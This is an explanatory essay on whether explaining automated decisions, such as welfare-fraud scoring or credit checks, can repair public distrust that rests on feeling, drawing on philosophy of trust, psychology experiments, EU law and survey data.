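# Whether explaining AI decisions can repair public distrust that rests on feeling

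## What trust, distrust and an AI explanation are

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or largely shapes. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applications, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. Many people distrust these decisions. Governments, companies and researchers often respond by explaining them. They publish an account of how the model works, or they tell the person which facts about her produced the result. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that builds tools for producing such explanations.

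It clearly makes sense to explain a model to someone who distrusts it because she misunderstands what it does or doesn't know. It is less clear what an explanation can do for someone who fears the model, is angry at the office that uses it, or feels wronged by that office. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on what we mean by trust, distrust and explanation, and people in this debate use all three words loosely.

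### Trust and reliance

Much research on trust in machines starts from a 1995 definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. *From the Head or the Heart?* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2021) uses their wording to define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and she is willing to be vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control what it does.

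The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports that most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what the factor is. Some think the truster counts on the other's goodwill, and others think she expects the other to honour a commitment. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what a person can feel when things go wrong. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, while someone whose friend lets her down may feel betrayed. Trust is an attitude towards the trusted party, whereas trustworthiness is a property of that party, so an office can be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse.

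By Baier's test, a scoring model looks a lot like the alarm clock. The people who could betray a welfare applicant are the officials who bought the model, set its threshold and act on its output. Much of what seems to be trust in AI is therefore probably trust in them. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a small case from Vienna that fits this. Cech and Wagner helped residents of one district design a tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but it did little to sway them. They trusted the tool largely because it was made by researchers rather than a for-profit company.

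XAI researchers often define trust more narrowly. Atf and Lewis, for instance, define it as confidence in a system and its predictability, and explicitly exclude the emotional side of trust between people. This definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know whether a doctor will use a diagnostic tool. But a finding that explanations raise trust in this sense may not apply to people who are angry.

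### Beliefs and feelings

Mayer and colleagues also named three qualities that the truster has to believe the other party has. *Ability* is competence in the matter at hand. *Benevolence* is wishing the truster well, apart from any profit in doing so. *Integrity* is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. A welfare applicant might think the city's model is accurate and still doubt that the city cares what happens to her, or that it follows its own rules when they are inconvenient. An explanation of the model is mostly evidence about ability. It can also be evidence about integrity if it lets her check that the city did what it had announced, but it contains almost nothing about benevolence.

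In 1995, Daniel McAllister, who studied cooperation between people in organisations, distinguished trust based on beliefs from trust based on feeling. Cognition-based trust comes from what a person takes to be good reasons, such as a colleague's record of doing the job well. Affect-based trust comes from an emotional bond between people who care about each other's welfare and believe that the care is mutual. The sociologists Lewis and Weigert had drawn a similar distinction ten years earlier. There is some evidence that it also applies to trust in machines. According to Zhang and colleagues, Madsen and Gregor found in 2000 that people's trust in computerised decision aids had both components, and that the affective one was the stronger indicator of overall trust.

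Few people suppose that a scoring model cares about them in return, so affective trust in an automated decision has to mean feeling safe with the office that uses the model, or confident of its goodwill. This is weaker than the bond between colleagues that McAllister described. McAllister also studied trust rather than distrust, which may not divide the same way. If it does, cognitive distrust rests on beliefs about a system's accuracy, competence or honesty, and affective distrust rests on feelings such as fear, anger, contempt or a sense of betrayal. Questionnaires score the two kinds of trust separately, but they are hard to tell apart in ordinary life. Anger usually includes a belief that somebody did something wrong, and "they don't care about people like me" could be a belief about benevolence, a feeling, or both. Whether affective distrust is a separate kind of distrust is an open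 question.

### Why distrust is more than missing trust

Someone who has never heard of the city's model neither trusts nor distrusts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about distrust accept that a person can do neither, and they also separate distrust from simply not relying on someone. If I don't ask a colleague for help because she is busy, she will not mind, but if she learns that I distrust her for no good reason, she will probably be hurt or angry, because distrust implies an accusation.

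Katherine Hawley and Jason D'Cruz disagree about what distrust accuses someone of. For Hawley, to distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment to do something but decline to rely on her to do it. D'Cruz objects with the case of a financier who buys insurance against borrowers' defaults. The financier thinks the borrowers are committed to paying and does not rely on them to pay, yet it seems odd to say that he distrusts them. D'Cruz defines distrust as a tendency to withdraw from reliance or vulnerability because one construes the other party as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity. These three qualities are nearly the opposites of the three beliefs in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. "Construe" is also looser than "believe", and it seems to leave room for a way of seeing someone that is partly a feeling.

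A leaflet explaining the city's decisions can inform a resident who has no opinion of the city, but a resident who already sees the city as hostile will interpret the leaflet in that light. People who distrust an institution normally avoid it, but someone who needs welfare has to keep applying, even if she otherwise keeps as much distance from the office as she can. A steady flow of applications is therefore poor evidence that applicants trust the process.

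Distrust is also not always a fault to repair. Drawing on the political writings of Martin Luther King Jr., Meena Krishnamurthy describes it as a confident belief that others, through fear, ignorance or something else, will not act justly. She values it because it can move people to resist tyranny.

### Three ways to explain one decision

Suppose a woman applies for welfare in a city where a model helps choose which applications to investigate. The model estimates the probability that an application warrants investigation, and the city sends every application above 0.25 to an investigator. The model gives hers about 0.33. This case is invented, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed a real model of this type in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

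The city could give her an *account of the process*: what data the model uses, which past cases the city trained it on, what the threshold is, what an investigator may do with a flagged application and who can overrule the flag. Every applicant would get the same text.

It could also give her the *factor contributions*, meaning how far each fact about her moved the score. This is easy if the model is additive, that is, if its score is a sum of separate parts. Such models usually do the adding in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A log-odds score s turns back into a probability through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Her score builds up like this:

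| Step | Contribution | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Several addresses | +0.7 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Missing asset records | +0.9 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Earlier valid claim | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

The contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability. Adding 0.9 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.5, while the change in probability depends on the rest of the score.

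An explainable boosting machine is a more flexible model of the same family. Its general formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (1 if the application warrants investigation, 0 if not), so its expected value E[y] is the probability that the model estimates. The function g converts that probability into log-odds. β₀ is the starting value, each xᵢ is one fact about the applicant, and each fᵢ is a curve that gives that fact's contribution at every value it can take. The last sum covers a limited number of pairs of facts that matter jointly. Training builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only one fact. It cycles through the facts repeatedly, and each new tree corrects a little of the remaining error, a process called "boosting". The trees for each fact add up to a single curve, which anyone can plot and inspect. The applicant's model has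 no pair terms, which make a model harder to interpret. If missing records counted for more among people who move often, for example, neither fact's contribution could be given as a single number.

The remaining option is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have changed the result. With her asset records supplied, the +0.9 would have disappeared, and the total would have fallen to −1.6 and the probability to about 0.17, which is under the threshold. Having only one address would also have cleared her, with a probability of about 0.20. Both statements are true, but only the one about the records is useful to her now, and whoever writes the letter chooses which one to tell her.

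This applicant is a favourable case for explanation because the table shows the actual computation. With many other models, nobody can read the contributions directly, so tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate them after the fact. Atf and Lewis point out that such methods generally do not describe causes. They also cite Turpin's finding that the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes out may not reflect what drove its answer. The explanation this applicant gets is already true and complete, so if she remains distrustful, a better XAI tool would not have helped. She learns from the table that having had several addresses raised her score by 0.7, but not why it is fair to hold that against her. None of the three kinds of explanation was designed to answer that question.

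### How explanation became the standard remedy

Part of the push came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its XAI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and, according to Atf and Lewis, set off a surge of research. The programme aimed for systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The word "appropriately" matters because a user who learns that a system is bad should trust it less. Atf and Lewis describe a looser assumption as common, that explaining a system raises trust in it.

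In the European Union, an explanation is also a legal right. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In one Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the company that ran the check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court added that it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's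 interests against the customer's.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It could matter to the welfare applicant because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those taken solely by automated means, and the city could argue that a human investigator takes over after the flag. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on a system's output, although a flag may not yet be a "decision" in that sense either.

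It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the high-risk systems in question include those governing access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In July, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these systems, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. On a literal reading the right already applies, but a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

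The GDPR may change as well. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's reform proposal would move Article 22, which covers automated decisions, away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that the European Parliament should have its own in February. As of early December 2026, the existing GDPR rules still apply.

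The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) calls the right to an explanation "a cornerstone of fairness and transparency in digital markets". The court gave it a more modest purpose, which is to let the customer understand the decision and challenge it. An explanation can do that even if she still distrusts the company.

### From explanation to trust

For an explanation to repair distrust that rests on feeling, a whole chain has to hold:

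explanation → understanding → belief → feeling → trust

The applicant has to understand the letter, and she may not if it is full of log-odds. What she understands then has to change what she believes. She could follow every line of the table and still believe that the city picks on people like her, because nothing in the table contradicts that. The new belief has to change how she feels, but someone can think a model is accurate and still dread a visit from an investigator. Finally, the change in feeling has to make her more willing to be vulnerable to the city, for example by handing over original documents without keeping copies. Cognitive distrust is easier to repair, because changing a belief may be enough.

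The chain is a simplification. Feelings also affect what people believe and how carefully they read. Steps may also be skipped. A caseworker who sits down with the applicant for half an hour might calm her through courtesy alone, even if the applicant follows none of the arithmetic.

Suppose the early links hold. The applicant adds up the four numbers herself, gets −0.7 and agrees that the city calculated correctly. She also accepts that claims with missing records more often contain mistakes. But she had sent in her asset records, and the office lost them. She had several addresses because her landlord sold the building and she spent a year in short lets. She had vaguely suspected that the city held this against her, and the letter shows her by how much. She understands the score completely and is angrier than before. The city could look for the records or stop counting addresses, but a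 clearer account of the score would not help, because she has not misunderstood anything.

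## How distrust comes to rest on feeling

The welfare applicant's distrust grew out of her anger over a lost file. It is less clear why that anger should change how she reads the city's next letter, or why people with no grievance against the city also distrust its model. Four accounts from philosophy and psychology address these questions, and they differ on how much an explanation could reduce distrust.

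### Distrust as a way of seeing

In 1996 the philosopher Karen Jones argued that trust is an affective attitude that someone can have without believing the other party is trustworthy. *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust* (Mackenzie, 2020) describes Jones's truster as optimistic about the other party's goodwill and competence, and as expecting that party to respond favourably to being counted on. Distrust is the corresponding pessimism. Jones later called both attitudes "affective lenses" because they make some features of a situation stand out and others recede. Distrust may leave a welfare applicant thinking of little besides what the welfare office could do to her, which she would hardly think about if she trusted it.

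One reason to think distrust rests on feeling is that it often involves no particular prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jones's example of a salesperson at the door, whom a householder can distrust without expecting him to do anything wrong. Another reason is that trust and distrust both resist evidence. In Mackenzie's example, a woman who feels secure with her partner is unlikely to notice signs that he is unfaithful, while an insecure woman keeps looking for signs even if there are none.

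In 2019 Jones named the way such attitudes sustain themselves *affective looping*. An emotion loops when it gives a person grounds to keep feeling it, or to feel a related emotion that then supports the first. Suppose the applicant fears the office. Her fear makes her notice the warning about penalties in its letter and skim the paragraph about appeals. The warning gives her a reason to stay afraid, and she reads the next letter in the same way. Contempt can join the loop if she decides that only petty people would write to her like that, because she would also expect petty people to carry out their threats.

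In *Trust and Distrust* (2020), Jason D'Cruz adds that good behaviour may not stop distrust from reinforcing itself. He cites Trudy Govier's observation that people tend to treat even positive evidence about someone they distrust as misleading. Trying hard to look honest can even increase distrust. D'Cruz imagines a customer who zips up her bags before entering a shop and keeps her hands in view. Her visible effort may count against her, because confidence tricksters also work at looking honest. A city that publishes a glossy guide to its fraud model runs a similar risk.

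A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the reading. Suppose a resident gives the office a 20% chance of being honest, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(explanation | honest) / P(explanation | dishonest)

The top of the fraction is the probability that an honest office would produce this explanation, and the bottom is the probability that a dishonest office would. The table shows the result for two residents who both start at 20% and receive the same explanations.

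| How the resident reads the explanation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of honesty after one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, so twice as likely from an honest office | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Polished like a cover-up, so half as likely from an honest office | ½ | 11% | 3% |

The last column treats each explanation as independent evidence, which overstates their combined weight if the same press office wrote all three. Both residents calculate correctly but disagree about what dishonest offices tend to do, and the one who thinks such offices hire better writers may be right. The distrust becomes a loop in Jones's sense if the resident's fear or contempt determines the ratio. Each clearer letter from the city could then reduce trust a little further.

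This calculation involves no feeling, however, and that is the main weakness of the affective account. A calm person with a low opinion of the office and a theory about cover-ups would resist the evidence just as stubbornly, so resistance alone doesn't show that distrust is affective. *Distrust in the Balance*, a case study of a reorganised court of law, describes how distrust between judges and administrators amplified itself, but it does so in terms of perceptions and behaviours, which could fit either account.

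Philosophers who think trust is a belief also have an argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender may be optimistic about getting the money back, but she doesn't trust the borrower. If trust is a belief, she obviously lacks that belief, while Jones has to distinguish trusting optimism from wishful thinking. Looping probably does happen, but it is hard to say how often feeling drives it.

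### One feeling behind several judgements

Psychologists have tested a related idea by experiment. The *affect heuristic* is a mental short cut in which people consult their overall feeling about a thing when asked something more specific about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power and has to rate its risks may, in effect, ask herself how she feels about it. If she rates its benefits in the same way, she will rate the risks high and the benefits low. In reality, risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both risky and useless.

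*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reported two experiments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cigarettes and solar power. Some had about five seconds for each rating, and others had as long as they liked. The average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it, which makes sense if hurried people rely on an overall impression.

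The second experiment is more relevant to explanation. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated them again. Each student received only one kind of text, saying that the risk was high, that the risk was low, that the benefit was high, or that the benefit was low. After students read the low-risk text on nuclear power, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

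Finucane and colleagues infer that the text made students feel better about nuclear power, and that this feeling changed both ratings. If they are right, information changed a feeling, which should encourage anyone who hopes to repair distrust by explaining things. But the text described the industry's safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant, and stated that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. It did not explain how a reactor works. The nearest equivalent from a welfare office would be its error rate and the name of whoever checks its work, rather than a table of log-odds.

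The effect was also inconsistent. Only half of the texts moved their target rating in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The texts on nuclear power worked least often, perhaps because students already had strong feelings about it.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. News of high risk lowered benefit ratings by about 1.0 point on average, and news of low risk raised them by about 0.7. News of high benefit lowered risk ratings by about 0.6. News of low benefit left risk ratings roughly unchanged, which the affect heuristic does not predict.

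The link between the two judgements is fairly solid, but the role of feeling is less so, because neither team measured how people felt about the technologies. Efendic and colleagues accept that a more cognitive explanation remains possible. For instance, participants may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". A student might also reason that the government would not put inspectors in every plant of an industry without benefits.

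### Machines that seem to lack a mind

Some distrust may be specific to machines, whereas looping can happen with any office and the affect heuristic can apply to any hazard. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of driving, parole, medical and military decisions. In the first study, some participants read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and others read that a computer program would. Participants rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program.

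The proposed mechanism is mind perception. People see minds as having two sides, *agency* (the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions) and *experience* (the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear). They credit machines with some agency and almost no experience. They also tend to think that a moral decision requires both, perhaps because someone who feels nothing cannot sympathise with the person the decision affects. In Bigman and Gray's data, the perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel statistically accounted for part of the aversion. The aversion persisted when participants knew that the machine's decision had turned out well.

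If this is what bothers the welfare applicant, the table of contributions may make matters worse. She wanted someone to understand why she had moved so often, and the table shows that the model added 0.7 for several addresses without understanding why she had them. A vaguer letter might have let her imagine that somebody had thought about her case.

Studies of possible remedies only partly support the theory. Participants were less averse to the machine when it merely advised a human, and when the researchers very prominently told them that it was more expert. They were no less averse when the researchers made the machine seem more capable of feeling. This result does not fit the theory, because if people object to machines that cannot feel, they should object less to one that can. But participants may not have believed that the machine could feel.

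A statistical link between seeing no mind in a machine and objecting to its decisions also doesn't show which came first, since people who already dislike the idea may call the machine mindless as a result. "Aversion" here means only that people rated machine decisions as less acceptable than human ones. "It cannot think or feel" is a belief, and quite possibly a true one, so some of this distrust may be cognitive. The scenarios were also matters of life and death, unlike most credit checks. They predate chatbots that talk fluently about feelings, and people may now see more mind in a chatbot, though probably not in a scoring model.

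### Practices that seem wrong in themselves

Other people reject a practice whatever they think of the machine. Bigman and Gray quote a press release from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control: "Decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines." This objection doesn't depend on accuracy, so a better targeting system would not answer it. Psychologists use the term *moral conviction* for an attitude that someone holds as a matter of right and wrong rather than as a preference or a calculation. Someone could hold a moral conviction about welfare, for instance that a city must not rank poor people by how suspicious they look, however well it does so.

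Conviction can quickly lead to distrust. A person who thinks a practice is wrong gets angry when she learns that the city has adopted it, and concludes that officials who would do this would do other wrong things too. Explaining the model only gives her more detail about what she objects to. Her anger follows from a principle, so this is arguably the least emotional in origin of the four kinds of distrust, though it may be the fiercest.

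It is hard to tell who really holds such a conviction. Some people tell survey researchers that they would oppose a use of AI even if it proved safe and beneficial, but they may be picturing an ordinary, flawed model because a perfect one is hard to imagine. Stated principles can also depend on facts. A person who insists that a machine must never decide who gets welfare may relent on learning that an investigator decides and the model only advises, which would fit Bigman and Gray's findings on advisory machines. In that case, explaining the process would help.

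### Whether feelings contain judgements

Many philosophers and psychologists reject the view, assumed so far, that feeling gets in the way of evidence. On cognitive theories of emotion, an emotion is or contains a judgement, so to be angry with the city is partly to judge that it has wronged somebody. Similarly, in psychology's appraisal theories, an emotion arises from a person's assessment, or appraisal, of what an event means for her. Fear involves an appraisal of threat, and anger an appraisal that someone is to blame. According to the appraisal-tendency framework, an emotion also disposes people to judge future events along the same lines. Lu, Efendic and Feldman set out to test this framework again in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*.

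Jones is close to this camp. Mackenzie explains that Jones draws on quasi-perceptual theories, on which an emotion is a little like seeing. An angry person, for example, perceives an injustice, which may be real.

Knowles, D'Cruz, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue in *Humble Machines* that the public distrusts AI partly because AI systems are, in effect, distrustful of the public. An organisation that lends money or pays benefits worries about trusting the wrong people, so it sets up its system to err towards suspecting honest people.

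The welfare applicant can work out how far her own city leans that way. If the city wants to minimise expected cost, it should investigate an application with probability p of warranting it whenever

p × (cost of missing a case) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless investigation)

At the threshold, the expected harm of investigating equals the expected harm of not investigating. A threshold of 0.25 therefore implies that a missed case is three times as bad as a needless investigation, because at that probability a needless investigation is three times as likely as a missed case. The city may have chosen the threshold only to keep its investigators busy, but the effect on her is the same. Her probability was 0.33, so if the model's probabilities are accurate, about two in three people with her score will be investigated needlessly. She may resent that, and her resentment includes an opinion about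 how much her time and peace of mind should count, which a better explanation of the score would not refute.

The real cases that Knowles and colleagues describe are harsher. New accounting software at the British Post Office began to show shortfalls at some branches. Managers assumed that the people running those branches had stolen the money, and the authorities prosecuted more than 700 of them, but the software was at fault. Many branch operators had paid the supposed shortfall because they knew that nobody would believe them over the system. The software was not AI, but anyone who followed the story has a reason to be afraid when an official says that the computer has found something. Officials who expect widespread fraud can also take a large number of flagged claims as proof that the system works.

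These cases show that fear and resentment of automated decisions can be reasonable, but not that most people's distrust comes from being misjudged. Many who distrust AI have never had a system misjudge them. A feeling can also contain a false judgement, as white Americans' fear of black men does. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote in 1990 that this fear went far beyond anything rational.

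Still, I think the objection rules out a sharp line between affective and cognitive distrust. In her *Response to Nancy Daukas* (2012), Jones recalls that she once thought belief was the easy half of the contrast, but the more she studied emotions, the less sure she was what a belief is. If the applicant's anger includes the thought that the city is careless, a questionnaire that scores her anger and her opinion of the city separately may be measuring one state twice.

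Her distrust being emotional also doesn't mean that reasons won't affect it. Her fear might ease if she learned that payments continue during an investigation, and her anger might ease if the office found her file and admitted losing it. An explanation of how the model adds up her score contains neither piece of information, so if it fails to calm her, it may just have been the wrong information.

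Defenders of the distinction can fairly reply that some emotions outlast the beliefs behind them. A nervous flyer can know that the plane is safe and still grip the armrest. Jones called the equivalent in distrust *recalcitrance*. As D'Cruz quotes her, we can believe that people are trustworthy "and yet be anxiously unwilling to rely". Distrust can also spread to related targets. The applicant might start to dread letters from the tax office, even though she believes nothing bad about it. If her fear were only a judgement, it should disappear when she drops the judgement, and it should not arise where she never made one.

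A cognitive theorist can answer that the flyer holds two conflicting judgements, or never quite gave up the first. The quasi-perceptual theorist can answer more neatly that a fear can persist in the way a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. But this means accepting that knowing the facts may not remove the fear.

The distinction therefore still holds, but it depends on what happens after a belief changes. Suppose the city finds the applicant's records, apologises and stops counting addresses. If she relaxes once she believes the office has reformed, her distrust was responsive to reasons all along, however angry she was. If she sincerely believes it two years later and still can't bring herself to open the office's letters, her distrust rests on feeling in a stronger sense, and more information about the office is unlikely to help much. Many people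 are probably somewhere in between, and their anger when the first letter arrives doesn't show where they fall.

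## How much of the public's distrust of AI is emotional

More Americans are negative than positive about AI, however pollsters word the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys, all of which used random samples rather than online volunteers. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected the opposite. In the Ipsos survey, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Strong views were mostly negative, with 17% answering "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

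Opinion is more mixed worldwide. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25. It found that 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% must have been both. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems (39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones).

These surveys are only a rough guide to how people feel about automated decisions, because "AI in daily life" includes chatbots and fake videos. Someone who hates both may have no opinion about credit scoring.

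### What "concern" measures

The 52% of respondents who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI aren't necessarily emotional about it, because people can be concerned without feeling much. A parent whose child is two hours late is probably frightened, while an auditor who can't find a receipt may feel very little, yet both are concerned. Pew asks how AI makes people "feel", but someone can answer with a calm estimate of what AI will do. Because the answer options compare concern with excitement, the 52% also includes both people with mild doubts and no enthusiasm and people who lie awake at night.

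Roser's article treats concern about AI as belief in a risk. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser adds these figures and concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. But when Ipsos asked people to judge the risk a month later, only 33% called the risk of human extinction high, according to ABC News. Both figures could be right. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may not call the risk high, but can still be very concerned, without feeling any fear, because that chance amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. Someone else might give the same answer because a film scared them.

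Asking about feelings and judgements separately helps a little. In an NBC News poll of registered voters that Smith (2026) reported in *Poll*, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, but only 46% had negative feelings about it. So at least 11% of voters judged AI to be more risky than beneficial without reporting negative feelings about it, though the affect heuristic may still have shaped their judgement.

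Pew also asked a question that is much closer to a plain belief, namely whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the answers by age:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
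| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65+ | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Among adults under 30, concern and the expectation of job losses rose together. Among those aged 50 to 64, concern fell by nine points while the expectation of job losses rose slightly, though that rise could be chance. Concern clearly involves more than a belief about jobs. It might still depend on other beliefs, and people near retirement have less reason to mind if jobs disappear over 20 years.

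People also rate some AI risks higher than others, which they would be unlikely to do if they were only expressing a mood. In the Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Half said AI was good for them personally, even though most thought it was bad for society. A general dislike of AI could still have raised all the risk ratings, but no one can tell from the answers by how much.

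University of Melbourne and KPMG's international survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that worry increased and trust declined between 2022 and 2024 across the 17 countries with data for both years. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from half to 75%, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71% to 44%. People's self-reported understanding of AI did not noticeably change over the same period, so a loss of understanding can't explain the loss of trust. People who know more about AI tend to trust it more, but they may have learned about it because they already liked it. In the survey's statistical model, trust depended most on whether people thought the laws were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that use AI. Explaining more clearly how an AI system works would not obviously improve either.

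### Opponents who say that benefits would not matter

Someone who would still object to AI after it had proved safe and useful seems to be objecting to something other than its risks. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, looks for such people. It starts with 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and finds that AI attracted about as much moral language as genetically modified food and vaccines. But this is evidence about journalists, and their readers may see things differently.

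The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI, such as AI-generated art, legal AI and AI companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it. Most opponents said their view would not change even if the use proved safe and beneficial (consequence insensitivity). Most also held that a little of the practice is as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity) and that it is wrong everywhere, including in places that accept it (universalism). Psychologists treat all three as signs of moral conviction. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses studied.

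Opponents were a minority, so people who would oppose a use of AI whatever its consequences are a smaller one. If 44% of the public oppose a use and just over half of them hold that view, this group makes up about 22% of the public. For a use that 6% oppose, the share can't exceed 6%. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the study, stresses that those who moralise AI are a minority "despite how loud they are".

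Some of these people may not have accepted the premise. If a woman thinks technology companies routinely hide the faults in their products, and a researcher asks her to suppose that AI has proved safe, she may wonder who proved it. If she answers that she would still object, she is expressing distrust of the proof, which is cognitive. Others may accept the premise and find it irrelevant. An illustrator who is angry that a company trained an image generator on her drawings without asking won't change her mind on hearing that the generator is safe and that customers like it. She might change it if the company paid her, but the researchers didn't ask about that, so her answer makes it look as if nothing would persuade her.

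Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralised AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. They may have reacted first and looked for arguments afterwards, but people whose reasons really were practical would also give practical reasons. And a person with several sufficient reasons for opposing something will still oppose it after someone refutes one of them.

The researchers also found that a single underlying factor best explained attitudes to the different uses. In its simplest form, a model of this kind says that

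xⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is a person's attitude to use j, F is her general stance on AI, λⱼ is how strongly that stance shows up in this attitude, and eⱼ is whatever is specific to the use. If the attitudes and F are all standardized, the attitudes to two uses correlate at λ₁λ₂. With both λs at 0.7, the correlation would be 0.49, and the general stance would account for about half of the variation in each attitude. An earlier draft of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* took the single factor to support the idea that moral intuitions come first and guide later reasoning. The model shows that people who object to one use tend to object to others, but it can't establish that intuitions come first. A low opinion of technology companies would have the same effect, since it applies to everything they make.

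There is also evidence that consequences matter a good deal. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 uses with 589 Americans. Each participant saw 12 uses, ticked which of five qualities applied to each (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or a threat to accountability), and then rated how acceptable it was. Together, the five qualities predicted the average acceptability of a use very accurately. This is compatible with a single factor underlying attitudes to AI, because a person can dislike AI in general and still dislike the riskier uses more. It counts against the idea that the public ignores risks and benefits, although someone who is repelled by the thought of a robot lover may tick "risky" only because of that feeling.

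Participants' later behaviour is stronger evidence of moral conviction than their answers, because avoiding AI could mean giving up a benefit. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited people back 75 and 573 days after they had first taken part, and gave them a task in which using AI could benefit them. A moralisation score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42% less use of AI. But people who simply doubted that the AI's help was any good would also have used it less.

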